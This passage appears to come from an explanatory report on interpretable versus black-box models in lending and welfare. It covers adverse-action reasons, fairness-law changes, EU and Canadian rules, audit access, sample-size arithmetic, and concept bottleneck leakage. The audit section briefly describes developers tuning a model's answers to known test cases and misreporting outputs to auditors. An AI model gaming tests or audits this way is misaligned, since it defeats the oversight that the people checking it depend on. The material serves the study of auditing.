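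*Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explains what counts as a reason. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender must name "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

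A lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The applicant from the loan scorecard, for example, scored 201 when she needed more than 210. The averages here are invented.

| Input | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Property | 38 | 41 | 3 |
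| Amount | 43 | 44 | 1 |
| Instalments | 36 | 37 | 1 |
| Past approvals | 33 | 34 | 1 |
| Employment | 42 | 36 | −6 |

The lender would put duration first and property second. The CFPB also lets the lender compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, which might change the order.

The letter can be very short. The CFPB says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our applicant could get a letter that says only "loan duration" and "property". The regulation does not require the lender to tell her that she could have had the loan by asking to repay it in 12 months, even though the lender could quickly work that out from the scorecard.

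A boosted ensemble doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each input, because the effect of one input can depend on the others. A lender could calculate Shapley values, using applicants who just passed as the baseline, and report the inputs that lowered the score most. The CFPB accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But both of those methods rely on a separate score for each factor, so it is unclear how a lender would prove similarity for a model without such scores.

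Some post-hoc methods could also lead a lender to break the rule. One version of Shapley values gives credit to inputs the model never uses if they are correlated with inputs it does use. A lender using that version might tell an applicant that she was refused because of the tax she paid, when the model had scored only her income. The operator of a boosted ensemble therefore needs to check that the model uses the input named in each reason, and can rerun the application with that input changed to confirm that it mattered. A scorecard operator might send the same letter, but could prove it was correct by adding six numbers.

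Standard forms can cause a similar problem. Under an appendix to Regulation B, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender may not just tick the closest reason on a sample form. If it looks only at references from banks, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A form is less likely to list the true reason when a model's inputs are unusual. This can happen with any model, but black-box models tend to have more unusual inputs.

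In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, as summarised in Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

### The end of the federal effects test

Regulation B has changed much more on discrimination. Until 2026, a lender could violate it with a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than another and had no legitimate business justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and the old regulation called it the effects test. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test, effective 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its own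 supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Suppose a scorecard deducts points for renting, and an outcome test shows that it approves 60 percent of white applicants and 40 percent of black applicants. Under the old rule, that gap could be the start of a case against the lender, but under the new one the CFPB would want evidence that the lender intended to discriminate. A list of inputs would show whether the model uses race directly, and a lender can supply that list as easily for a boosted ensemble as for a scorecard. But neither a curve nor a SHAP chart shows why a developer chose an input, so an investigator would learn more about intent from the lender's emails and design notes.

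The rule may not last. It drew roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to strike it down (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*), and the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict anti-discrimination rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). A national lender therefore has good reason to compare approval rates and errors across groups, whichever model it uses.

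### Meaningful information in European law

European law entitles customers refused by an automated decision to more than a list of the factors used. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

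The court ruled that she had a right to know, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

A lender could not satisfy this ruling just by publishing a black-box model's code, and using an interpretable model is not automatically enough either. An EBM with thirty curves is readable, but a customer who received all thirty might reasonably complain that they didn't explain the decision in her own case. A six-line scorecard is much closer to what the court wants, and the lender could add that a 12-month loan would have scored 211 points and passed.

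The operator of a boosted ensemble could write almost the same sentence after rerunning the model with a duration of 12 months. The court did not require the smallest change that would alter the decision, which might be hard to find. A chart of Shapley values would probably be a worse answer, because in John-Mathews's experiment such a chart did little to help people see how to change a refused application.

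The ruling also requires a company that says the information would reveal a trade secret to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This helps people refused on the basis of an undisclosed model, whether black-box or interpretable, and it could have shortened disputes like the one over the French family-benefits score.

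### The AI Act's duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. None of the Act's articles requires an interpretable model.

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the system's general logic, its main design choices, its data and its test results.
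- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 13 requires it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output and overrule it.
- Article 86 gives a person affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision.

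*Transparent AI* says the Act obliges providers to make their systems interpretable by users, which is true only in a weak sense, because a user can interpret an output without being able to read the model. For example, a loan officer can interpret a score of 0.3 produced by a thousand decision trees if she knows it means that about 30 in 100 similar borrowers default. Article 14 also mentions interpretation tools that can help the people in charge of oversight, so the legislators evidently expected some high-risk systems to need them.

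Under Article 13, the scorecard lender could include the card in the instructions for its staff. The other lender would have to describe what its model can and cannot do, how accurate it is, and how to use any explanations that come with it. Both would have to supply the same test results and keep the same kind of logs. As with the American guidance, a hand-written scorecard might be exempt from these duties, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

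Most of this is not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply to uses such as lending and benefits from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so a refused borrower may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either, and the GDPR ruling is the stronger tool for now.

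### Canada's guideline for banks and insurers

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers banks and insurers and applies to machine learning as well as older statistical models. Each institution must keep a list of its models, rate the risk of each one and match the depth of its reviews to that rating. A model's complexity, autonomy or effects on customers can raise its rating.

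The approach is close to the American one, but Canadian institutions cannot assume that OSFI will overlook a failure to follow it. A lender with a scorecard would hand over the scorecard, the reasons for its design, its risk rating and its review records. The documents for a boosted ensemble would be of the same kinds, but probably with a higher rating, a deeper review and more evidence that the lender's staff understand what drives the model's outputs.

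### Should the law require interpretable models?

Rudin thinks such rules are not enough. She proposes banning the deployment of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril made a similar suggestion in an article that Guillaud quotes in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (2026). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) is a little more cautious. It recommends interpretable models by default in fields such as criminal reoffending, where outcomes are noisy and earlier studies have found that such models perform well.

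Rudin argues that companies profit from complexity, which may be why a law is needed to make them choose an interpretable model even when it performs as well as a black box. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its business if a court replaced COMPAS with a three-line rule list. Kayser-Bril also argues that nobody will pay for a few conditions that they can apply in their head. The market may therefore not supply such models, but this reasoning applies mainly to vendors, since a bank that builds its own scorecard has no such reason to avoid an interpretable one.

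Interpretable models may also have an advantage when operators update them. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users of a black box often cannot tell how a new version differs from the one they had learned to work with. With a scorecard, a loan officer can compare the two versions and see, for example, that applicants who rent now lose five more points, and a supervisor could do the same.

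A common objection to such rules is that they would keep out better models. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that supervisors may need to accept less explainable models if they perform better and have adequate safeguards. Where such models determine how much capital a bank must hold, it suggests limiting them to certain kinds of risk or setting a minimum for their results. According to a commentary on the paper at cdbf.ch, strict explainability rules in effect prohibit the most advanced models. This is a good objection to a general ban on black boxes, but a weaker one to Rudin's proposal, which would apply only when the black box is no better than an interpretable model.

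Deciding when two models are equally accurate is harder. Suppose a boosted ensemble makes one percentage point fewer mistakes than an EBM on 1,000 test cases, and the margin of error is 1.4 points, as in the earlier lending example. If the lender has to prove that the black box is better, it cannot, and must use the EBM. If the supervisor has to prove that the EBM is within half a point, it cannot do so either, and the lender can keep the black box. With 10,000 cases, the margin would be small enough for the lender to prove that the black box is better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises Rudin's position as placing the burden of proof on whoever claims that the interpretable model is worse. That seems reasonable for a large bank with plenty of data, but it would force a small lender to give up a more accurate model because it had too few cases to prove the difference.

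The lender could also skew the comparison in its favor by tuning the EBM badly. And a law would have to define "interpretable", which researchers have not managed to do. A lender could technically comply with a decision tree of 4,096 end points or an additive model of 4,000 terms, even though no one would read either.

The mandate might also apply less often than its supporters expect. It would probably apply where an EBM performs as well as boosted trees, as on the credit card data in the earlier benchmark. But a lender using a newer black box such as TabPFN-3 might well be able to show that no interpretable model was as good.

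A law requiring interpretable models would not give supervisors everything they want, even where it applied. Amsterdam's EBM would have complied, but the city still had to test the model's outcomes to discover that it was biased. Unless the law also required such tests, the city could have started the pilot without knowing about the bias.

Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This looks like the better first step. It requires no legal definition of equal performance, and American banks could treat it as a form of the benchmarking that SR 26-2 already accepts. The lender with the boosted ensemble would also submit results from an EBM or scorecard tested on the same cases, and explain why the difference in accuracy justified using the ensemble. The lender could still tune the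 simpler model carelessly, so a supervisor would sometimes need to ask someone else to build one from the same data.

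## What makes a model ready for audit?

Rules for lenders only work if someone can check what a lender says about its model. A model is ready for audit when an independent reviewer can get the records, tests and access she needs to check those statements. Engineering guides often give auditability as a reason to choose a readable model. SE-ML's *Employ Interpretable Models When Possible*, an entry in a catalogue of good practices for machine-learning teams, recommends such models partly because they help make systems auditable. One way to test this claim is to go through what a reviewer would ask for.

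### The audit file

A reviewer examining a bank's loan model two years after it went into use will want roughly the ten items below, most of which also appear in the American guidance on model risk. The last column shows whether using a scorecard or an EBM instead of a boosted ensemble supplies the item, makes it easier to produce, or makes no difference.

| Item | What the reviewer does with it | Effect of an interpretable form |
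|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose and owner | Checks that the bank still uses the model for its original job, and finds out who answers for it | No difference |
| Inventory entry | Finds out which models the bank has and where each one runs | No difference |
| Data lineage | Follows the training records back to their sources | No difference |
| Reproducible training | Builds the same model again from the same data | No difference |
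| Versioned model | Finds the version behind a past decision and sees what has changed since | Cheaper |
| Decision logs with inputs | Replays past decisions | No difference |
| Validation and subgroup results | Checks accuracy and error rates, overall and for each group | No difference |
| Independent challenge | Questions the design and the assumptions behind it | Cheaper |
| Monitoring and incident records | Sees whether performance has slipped and what the bank did about it | No difference |
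| Access for the reviewer | Runs her own tests | Cheaper |

An interpretable form supplies none of the ten items, makes three cheaper and makes no difference to seven.

Most of the seven are records that somebody has to make at the time. Nobody can tell from a scorecard which database its training records came from, or how many complaints it caused last year. The bank's staff can keep these records for either kind of model at about the same cost.

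The models differ least on reproducible training. Logistic regression converges to a single solution, so a reviewer with the right data and settings will get the same weights. Training EBMs and boosted ensembles usually involves random choices, so the bank has to save the settings that control them. This gives the simplest models a small advantage, but reproducing any model still requires the original data.

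The three cheaper items all save the reviewer time. Storing old versions costs the same for any model, but she can compare two scorecards by eye. A bank can give her complete access to a scorecard by emailing one page. Because that page reveals everything, a bank that considers its points a trade secret may be more reluctant to send it.

Independent challenge probably benefits most from interpretability. The Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies call it "effective challenge" and expect reviewers to have technical skill, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A skilled reviewer can question every line of a scorecard in an afternoon, but to challenge a boosted ensemble she has to design tests or build a second model for comparison. A readable model will not help if the head of lending can ignore her findings.

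The ten items differ in importance, although the count weights them equally. Skilled reviewers are expensive, so making a model cheaper to challenge may be worth more to a bank than several of the other items combined. But if the bank lacks decision logs or training data, a reviewer may be unable to check its main claims, even if she can easily read the model.

### Amsterdam's lost split

Amsterdam chose an EBM for its welfare model and was unusually open about it, but Lighthouse Reports found that the city could not recreate its own split between training and test data when it reran parts of its analysis. The city's data on the reweighted model also differed from what it had published in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the results were substantively the same.

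Developers keep test cases out of training because a model usually does better on cases it has already seen. Suppose an owner has 10,000 past cases, trains a model on 7,000 of them and keeps 3,000 for testing. The model is right on 90 percent of the training cases and 80 percent of the others. If the owner loses the split and draws a new one at random, about 70 percent of the new test cases will be ones the model trained on. The measured accuracy will then be about

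0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent

which is seven points too high. A reviewer who knows only that the owner has lost the split cannot tell whether the owner's original 80 percent was honest.

The EBM's curves could not help because they show what the model learned but not which cases it learned from. Saving a list of the case numbers in each part of the split solves this problem. Saving only the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) is riskier, because it reproduces the split only if the records, their order and the software have not changed. If the city deletes one person's file for privacy reasons, for example, the split may change.

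The lost split probably did little harm to the main findings about bias, which came from applications outside the training data. Because the city ran the tests, Lighthouse Reports had to trust the numbers it returned. The newsroom acknowledges that they could have been wrong or even invented, but it saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. It thinks similar remote testing could become a template for other public bodies. If so, saved splits and versions would matter even more, because an outsider who cannot see the records has few other ways to check the totals.

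### What can an auditor conclude from each kind of access?

Auditors also use "black box" to describe what the owner lets them see. An auditor who can only send cases to a model and look at the answers has "black-box access", even if the model is a five-line scorecard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to its data and documents. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of the internals.

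| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Choose inputs and see outputs | That a fault exists, and how common it is among cases like those she tried |
| Model internals (white-box) | Inspect the weights and intermediate values, and retrain the model | Which part of the model causes a fault and, sometimes, that a certain fault cannot occur |
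| Training data and documents (outside-the-box) | Read the data, code, design notes and internal test results | Which data or decisions led to a fault, and how the owner responded to it |

An auditor can prove that a model has a fault by querying it, but she cannot rule one out this way. If she tries 1,000 random applications and finds no fault, she can be 95 percent confident that any fault affects fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar applications. A fault could still affect every applicant of a kind she never tried. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem.

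Access to a model's internals can settle some of these questions. A short rule list that does not mention race cannot use race directly for any applicant, tested or not. Software can confirm the same for a boosted ensemble by searching every tree for that input. Readable models have a larger advantage when an auditor wants to know how inputs combine. She can check one curve and a few pairwise terms of an EBM to see whether a higher income ever lowers the score. For a neural network, she may have to rely on research tools that Casper and colleagues describe as imperfect.

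Owners do not always allow this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading AI companies rarely, if ever, receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation about training. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could give auditors access while protecting their secrets by letting them run tests through a remote connection or work in a secure on-site room.

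Authors also define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, includes the training data in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it separately. The phrase "white-box access" is therefore ambiguous on its own in an audit report, and the report's author should list the files she received.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum for any audit, because they provide evidence about the actual system and work for any type of model. Whether an auditor needs more depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this by training neural networks to audit other models, varying how many queries the auditor could make, how much of the model it could see, and how large the auditor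 was.

One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small neural networks with gaps of different sizes. Access to the networks' internals reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was large enough, and using a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The result for queries makes sense, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. The benefit of a larger auditor may come partly from the method, since a person could estimate the gap by subtracting one average from the other.

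By contrast, when a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different case, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers detected the dishonesty no better than chance (AUC 0.50), however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC on average, and access to all the internal layers added about 0.11 more.

These audited models were all small neural networks with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a bank's model. An auditor with her own copy of a model could also avoid the problem by running each case herself and comparing the result with the bank's logs. She could do this by hand for a scorecard or on a laptop for a boosted ensemble. She needs the copy and the logs, but she doesn't need to be able to read the model.

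### Do explanations reduce the number of queries?

An owner who won't hand over a model may still agree to explain its answers. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much these explanations can help an auditor test whether a model is sensitive to an input, meaning that changing that input alone can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of applications that differ only in that input. If the two applications get different decisions in 1 percent of such pairs, she needs to try about 300 pairs for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

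For a linear model, she may need just one query. The model makes its decision from the sign of a weighted sum:

h(x) = sign(w · x + b)

The owner could answer each query with the decision and a counterfactual, which here means the closest possible application that would get the opposite decision. Yadav and colleagues proved that an auditor would then need only one query to determine with certainty whether any chosen input affects the model's decisions. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, so the difference between the two applications is always proportional to the weights w.

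For example, a bank refuses an applicant if 2 × debt − 1 × income is above zero, and ignores age. An applicant has a debt of 3 and an income of 1 (both in tens of thousands of euros) and is 40 years old. Her score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the closest point on the boundary is a debt of 1, an income of 2 and an age of 40. Subtracting that point from her values gives 2, −1 and 0, which in this case are exactly the hidden weights. The auditor can see that the model uses debt and income but not age.

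Other explanations help less reliably. For a decision tree, the owner can report the path behind each decision. The auditor may still need about as many queries as the tree has nodes in the worst case, but in experiments she usually needed far fewer. On a credit default dataset, auditing a tree with 1,030 nodes took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. Anchors, which give a range of inputs within which the decision stays the same, don't reduce the number of queries in the worst case. In an experiment on census data with more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries.

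Linear models and trees are both readable, however. If the owner disclosed the model, the auditor could check for a nonzero weight on the input or a split that tests it, without querying the model. The theorem therefore shows how explanations can partly make up for secrecy, but not how they could make up for complexity. For a neural network, finding the closest counterfactual is hard, and one counterfactual would describe only the nearest part of a boundary that may curve.

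Yadav and colleagues also assume that the model's owner is truthful. But an owner can produce post-hoc explanations that make the model look better than it is, so an auditor should check the owner's explanations rather than treat them as independent evidence.

Checking the explanations may take more samples than they save. Yadav and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs on the order of 10,000 samples to verify an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 1 percentage point, but only on the order of 100 to look for an effect in 1 percent of pairs without using the anchors. They recommend ignoring the anchors if the owner is likely to lie.

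Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, reach a similar conclusion about an auditor who has only a set of decisions and the explanation for each. To check a local explanation, such as one from LIME, the auditor needs decisions on other people in the small region around the applicant where the explanation applies. They proved that the number of cases the auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest such region.

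That share can be tiny. In a deliberately awkward, artificial example, they showed that a linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Explanations of simple tables with few inputs may cover enough people to check, and the framework leaves out Shapley values. Still, they conclude that customers who pool their letters can never guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor with more access to the model will have to do it.

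A scorecard has an advantage in an audit because it applies to every applicant, so the auditor can check it against any logged decision. If a bank showed her a card that disagreed with 5 percent of the bank's logged decisions, she would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mismatch in 59 random cases.

### How many cases does an outcome test need?

Comparing error rates between groups takes many more cases, and the model's form makes no difference to the number. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's false positive rate is higher for one group than another, when the true rates are 30 and 25 percent. She wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of cases she needs in each group is

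n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

The formula contains only the two error rates and the standard she has set, so the number of cases needed is the same for a scorecard and a neural network. Detecting a gap half as wide, 27.5 against 25 percent, would take about 4,850 cases per group, while detecting one as wide as the gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants in Amsterdam, 44 against 26 percent, would take about 106.

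The 1,250 cases in each group must all be truly negative, such as welfare applications that were in order, because the false positive rate is calculated only from negative cases. If each group had the same share of such applications as in Amsterdam, the auditor would need about 3,100 non-Dutch and 2,400 Dutch applicants.

She also has to know which cases are truly negative. A bank never learns whether the people it refused, who are the possible false positives, would have repaid, and reading its model does not reveal this. To find out, the bank would have to approve some applicants at random, much as the French benefits fund had inspectors check randomly selected files.

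In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated what happens when an auditor gets too few cases. They trained models to predict reoffending among about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia, and compared how often the models labelled black and white people as likely reoffenders. The true difference was 7 percentage points, to the disadvantage of black people. With samples of 1,000, more than 10 percent of the estimates wrongly suggested a disadvantage for white people, and with samples of 500, a quarter did.

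These simulations also retrained the model and resampled each test set. That adds variation, so a single sample of 1,000 would probably mislead an auditor less often than this. Zaccour and colleagues repeated their experiments with boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression and found that the type of model did not affect the results.

### When nobody recorded the group

Even with records of many decisions and outcomes, an auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to each one. Group membership is often the hardest missing data to obtain. A bank can start keeping better logs immediately, but it may never have asked its customers about their ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the collection of such data.

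From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a model to help decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The model was a set of rules simple enough for almost anyone to read, based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that the rules led to unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background, and that this went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

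The rules did not show which students had a migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reported that earlier estimates had relied on surnames and guesswork. When the national statistics office supplied totals by country of origin, the bias proved stronger than estimated.

Holstege and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. They used software to sort 214,599 students into three clusters, looking for groups that the rules treated differently. The rules classed 50 percent of one cluster as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 percent of the other two. According to the statistics office's totals, about 41 percent of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 percent of the others.

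This is less impressive than it sounds, because the software built the clusters from the same three facts that the rules used. It was almost bound to find the students the rules gave high scores, and anyone who read the rules could have described those students. Only the data on origin showed that they were disproportionately from migrant families. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts. They also had to compare high-risk classifications instead of errors, because DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in their data.

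Partial data on groups can also mislead. Suppose a model wrongly flags 360 of 1,200 truly negative people in group A (30 percent) and 300 of 1,200 in group B (25 percent). It also wrongly flags 140 of another 500 truly negative people whose group was not recorded. If those 140 all belonged to group B and the remaining 360 to group A, the true rates would be 23 percent for A and 33 percent for B, reversing the gap. The real split is unlikely to be so extreme, but a reader cannot judge the risk without knowing how many people have no recorded group.

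New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires published bias audits to include the number of people whose demographic group is unknown, as *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains. If an employer has guessed people's groups, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would have the auditor ask for evidence of how the employer made those guesses and why the method was appropriate.

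The New York rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this can exclude the people the law is meant to protect. The objection is fair, but gaps are hard to detect in small groups. If a group makes up 2 percent of a bank's applicants, an auditor would need about 670 truly negative cases from it (applicants who would repay) to detect the same gap of 30 against 25 percent. If 80 percent of applicants would repay, that means about 42,000 applications in total. Publishing the small group's figures with their margin of error would be more informative than leaving them out.

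Auditors do not always need each person's ethnicity to compare groups. Zaccour and colleagues found that group totals were usually accurate enough, even with random noise added to protect privacy. With more than 5,000 cases, the estimates stayed reliable under strong protection. A statistics office could match an agency's decisions to its own records and return only a small table of group totals. DUO had 248,649 students with grants in 2014, far more than such a table requires.

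## Can large neural networks be made interpretable by design?

Scorecards, rule lists and EBMs all depend on inputs that are already meaningful, such as age, income or blood pressure. The inputs from a photograph are pixel values, which have no such meaning individually. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 of these numbers. An EBM could in principle learn a curve for each one, but a reader would learn nothing from a curve for the amount of red at row 40, column 52. If the photographer moves the camera slightly, the same object falls on different pixels and most of the inputs change.

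Single words mean more than single pixels, but their effect depends on the words around them. Madsen and colleagues use the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" as an example. A points system would have to give "handsome" a fixed number of points, although the next two words cancel most of the praise. (The neural network in their example also gets this review wrong, giving the correct label, "negative", a probability of only 0.18.) Adding a term for every pair of words would be impractical because a vocabulary of 20,000 words has about 200 million pairs.

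Designers who want an interpretable network have to create meaningful units inside it. As these units, they have tried named concepts, patches of example images, and groups of weights small enough to study one by one.

### Named concepts in the middle

As a formula, the two stages of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) are

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g is a neural network that gives each named concept a score, and f turns those scores into the answer y. Koh and colleagues turned ordinary image networks into CBMs by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. During training, they penalised each unit for differing from a person's label for that concept. Their knee x-ray model used ten concepts, and their bird model used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to tell 200 species apart.

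Suppose, with made-up numbers, that f for the knee model is

severity = 0.3 + 1.2 × bone spur + 1.0 × narrow joint

and that g gives an x-ray 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for narrow joint. The severity is 0.3 + 1.08 + 0.2 = 1.58. If a radiologist rejects the spur, she changes 0.9 to 0. The computer runs f again, and the severity falls to 0.5.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the true values of concepts. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on knee x-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 3. No radiologist took part, so the result assumes a user who always makes the right correction.

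Whether concept bottleneck models (CBMs) were less accurate than an ordinary network depended on the task. On x-rays, the best CBMs had a slightly smaller error (0.418 against 0.441), and one of them needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5 percent of photographs. A CBM misclassified 19.9 percent when the researchers trained its concept and answer stages together, and 24.0 percent when they trained them separately. Training the stages together lets the final answer influence the concept scores, which improves accuracy but can make the scores less faithful to the concepts they are named after.

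CBMs were also more accurate when the training data contained a misleading cue. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test images, and the best CBMs misclassified 48.2 percent. The CBMs probably did better because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds.

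### Leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, a score of 0.62 for "bone spur" can carry information unrelated to bone spurs, a problem researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the data, then built a model with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", to tell odd digits from even ones. Both concepts were false for every image, so without leakage the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

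The model could do this because its concept scores were probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. For example, a nine might look slightly more like a four than a one does, and so get a slightly higher score for "four". The second stage can use such small differences to separate the digits. Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the first stage before they trained the second, so leakage does not require training the two together.

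Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes much of the extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50 percent in 2022 tests with deliberately useless concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry more information about simple images than one might expect.

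Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two CBMs on artificial images of coloured shapes, and both got nearly every concept and answer right. The team then replaced all the concept scores with the true values, as a perfectly informed user would. One model did as well as a second stage trained on the true concepts, but the other did 67 percentage points worse. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as a correct "yes", so the difference between them can encode other information, which is lost when both are replaced with the true value.

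To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a concept's score and its true value each reveal about the answer:

leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y before anyone knows the concept. I(ĉ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the score ĉ removes, and I(c; y) is how much the true value c removes. If the score removes 50 percent of the uncertainty and the true value only 20 percent, the leakage is 0.3. A negative result counts as zero. Across eight test settings, the average of this measure over all concepts had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy models lost under full correction.

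In their medical example, a CBM recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of those concepts. The network may encode its estimate of the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that estimate too.

Some newer concept bottleneck models use a model trained on images and text to score concepts, so people don't have to label them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that one such design has strong leakage because its second stage picks up information about the answer from the exact scores.

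### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model cannot reliably identify reptiles from a list that omits scales. With only 22 concepts for the 200 bird species, a strict CBM was right 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for a CBM with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units.

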